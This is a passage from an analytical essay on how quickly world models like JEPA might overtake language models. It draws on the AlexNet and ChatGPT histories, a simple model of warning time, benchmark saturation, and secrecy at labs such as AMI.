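The agents' abilities are also uneven. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs and 72% of attempts to answer technical questions, but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). World-model researchers depend on such environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents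 still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain serious mistakes. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to delegate.

Agents did eleven times as much work per researcher in October as in May, but the effect on finished models looks small so far. Epoch AI, which created an index that combines many benchmarks, estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The comparison is loose, and research done this autumn may not affect a released model until next year.

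Byrnes doesn't rely on this part of the case. He expects language models to remain helpful tools, in the same category as programming libraries and search engines. OpenAI's staff seem to value them more than that. In a company survey of 101 research employees, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. But the companies that build language models have the most agents and the most chips to run them, and so far they mainly use the agents to build better language models.

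### What happened in 2012

AlexNet is an encouraging precedent for LeCun because it was a convolutional network, the design he is best known for. In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, with five guesses for each. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet reached 16.4%, while every other team remained above 25%.

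AlexNet's drop of 9.4 points equaled almost four years of progress at the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year. The jump in ability was real but smaller than AlexNet's reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examined whether the jump equaled more than ten years of earlier progress and concluded that it did not, although its trend line rests on only two years of data.

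Researchers switched to deep learning faster than their scores improved. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two entries to the ImageNet contest used deep learning in 2012, and almost all did a year later. AlexNet was the first entrant to beat AI Impacts' benchmark for a beginner, in 2012, but the contest's best error rate didn't fall below the 5.1% of a practised human until 2015.

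Existing resources made the takeover possible, much as the spare-compute argument predicts. The labelled photographs had been available since 2009, and the chips came from the video-game market. Three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming processors in under a week. A laboratory with a better algorithm could plausibly do the same with today's data and chips.

Anyone who followed only ImageNet had no warning, because no earlier deep network had done well there. But in August 2011, convolutional networks had recognised 99.46% of German traffic signs in a smaller contest, more than the human testers' 98.84%. The method was old, and LeCun's LeNet had been reading handwritten digits in 1998. For 14 years, convolutional networks worked well in niches and looked irrelevant to the rest of computer vision. JEPA has a similar record of good results on small problems, but so do many methods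 that never became dominant.

The rivals were also much weaker than language models are today. Older image-recognition programs were improving slowly, did one job and had no large business behind them, so a better method could replace them as soon as someone published it.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer better matches what LeCun predicts, because it led to systems that do thousands of tasks. Researchers at Google introduced it in June 2017 as a way to translate text. After three and a half days of training on eight processors, it scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, about two points better than any earlier system. Few people outside the field noticed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, reached a million users in five days and, by one estimate, had about 100 million two months later.

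Scores for the models in between show how much of this was a jump in ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

| Released or announced | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT | 70.0% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |

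Public attention to language models jumped when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but their measured ability had been climbing for years. ChatGPT's model scored only 2.5 points higher than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described eight months earlier. OpenAI had made its model much easier to use by training it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and had put it on a free website. World models could attract attention just as suddenly if someone turned a method that specialists already knew into a robot that anyone could buy.

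The transformer's climb took more than five years partly because GPT-4's training used almost a million times as much computation as the 2017 translation model's, and companies had to find the money and build the data centres for each increase. The climb is therefore weaker support for LeCun's gradual view than it seems. A JEPA the size of V-JEPA 2 would need only a few hundred times as much training computation as it uses now to match GPT-4's. If its developers increased that computation tenfold every four months, they would get there within a year.

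That is the best reason to think world models could be scaled up faster than language models were. But it holds only if each larger model works well enough to justify the next, and engineers don't lose months to training failures that appear only at a large scale. A JEPA trained with as much computation as GPT-4 would also have to be about as useful, and there is no evidence yet that it would be.

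### How much warning would there be?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the rival's speed affects the warning. Suppose language models score 100 on some broad measure of ability and gain 15 points a year. A rival starts at 20 and gains $g$ points a year. It catches up when $20 + gt = 100 + 15t$, so the crossing comes after

$$T = \frac{80}{g-15}$$

years. Suppose too that people start to take the rival seriously when it reaches half the leader's score. That happens after

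$$t_{\text{half}} = \frac{30}{g-7.5}$$

years, and the warning is the difference between the two. The last column of the table gives the time it takes the rival to go from 20% below the leader to 20% above, as a rough version of going from clearly behind to clearly ahead.

| Rival's gain per year | Reaches half the leader's score | Crosses | Warning | From clearly behind to clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
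| 30 points | 1.3 years | 5.3 years | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 points | 0.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 points | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

A rival that gains 30 points a year improves twice as fast as the leader, but everyone still has four years to prepare. At 100 points a year, the change takes less time than many companies need to renew a software contract. A sudden overtaking therefore requires a rival that improves several times faster than language models, and no published series of JEPA results shows improvement that fast.

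The weakest assumption is that the rival improves at a steady rate, because Byrnes expects the rate to change. Suppose the rival gains only 3 points a year for three years, which keeps it at a fifth of the leader's score. The rival then has 29 points and the leader has 145, and anyone who extended the trend would conclude that the rival would never catch up. Then its makers find the missing piece, and it gains 100 points a year. It passes the leader 1.4 years later, with less than 11 months of warning.

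Help from AI researchers would also change the timing. If it doubled both rates, to 30 points a year for the leader and 60 for the slower rival, the rival would overtake the leader after 2.7 years instead of 5.3, and the warning would shrink from four years to two. If it doubled only the leader's rate, the slower rival would still gain 30 points a year and never catch up.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

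An overtaking can also look sudden on one benchmark when ability has risen steadily. Suppose a system's ability $a$ rises by one unit a year, and its score on a test is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100\%}{1+e^{-2(a-5)}}.$$

The world model scores 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% in years 3 to 7. If language models stayed at 50% on this test, the world model would go from about a quarter of their score in year 4 to well above it in year 6, without any increase in its underlying rate of improvement.

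The blogger Zvi attributes this S-shape to how people write tests. Most benchmarks contain questions of fairly similar difficulty, so a system that can answer a few will soon be able to answer most. If the questions in the example ranged evenly from very easy to very hard, the score would rise by about 10 points a year through most of the range, and observers could see the newcomer catching up much earlier. Zvi says that almost no such benchmarks exist because designers have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Tests with tasks ranging from pushing a cup to clearing a table to running a kitchen for a week would show the progress of world models more clearly than another set of puzzles with T-shaped blocks.

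### Secrecy

All these estimates assume that outsiders see a rival's scores as soon as its makers do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so a much better model already existed when the public was marvelling at ChatGPT. If the makers of the fastest rival in the table kept their results private for the same seven months, outsiders would have less than two weeks of warning instead of more than seven months. With the slower rival, they would still have almost three and a half years of warning.

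AMI's silence therefore matters most if its method works unusually well. Cadena 3 reports that the company has started work in manufacturing and biomedicine, but that nobody outside knows which it will put first. Byrnes expects the makers of a new kind of AI to have little reason to release it early. If training is cheap, they don't need customers to pay for it, and their engineers would do better to improve the next version than to prepare the current one for sale. AMI's investors might disagree, though even they don't expect a product soon.

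Other developers are more open. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released a world model called PAN 2 on 11 November 2026. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the release includes the video model's weights and the full code for training and running it. PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, but then reconstructs the video so that people can check the prediction against what happened.

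Outsiders can measure PAN 2 and compare it with its successors, which gives them a kind of warning they can't get from AMI, because AMI keeps its work secret. But publishing a method that worked would also strengthen the spare-compute argument, because every company with a large data centre could start scaling it up at once.
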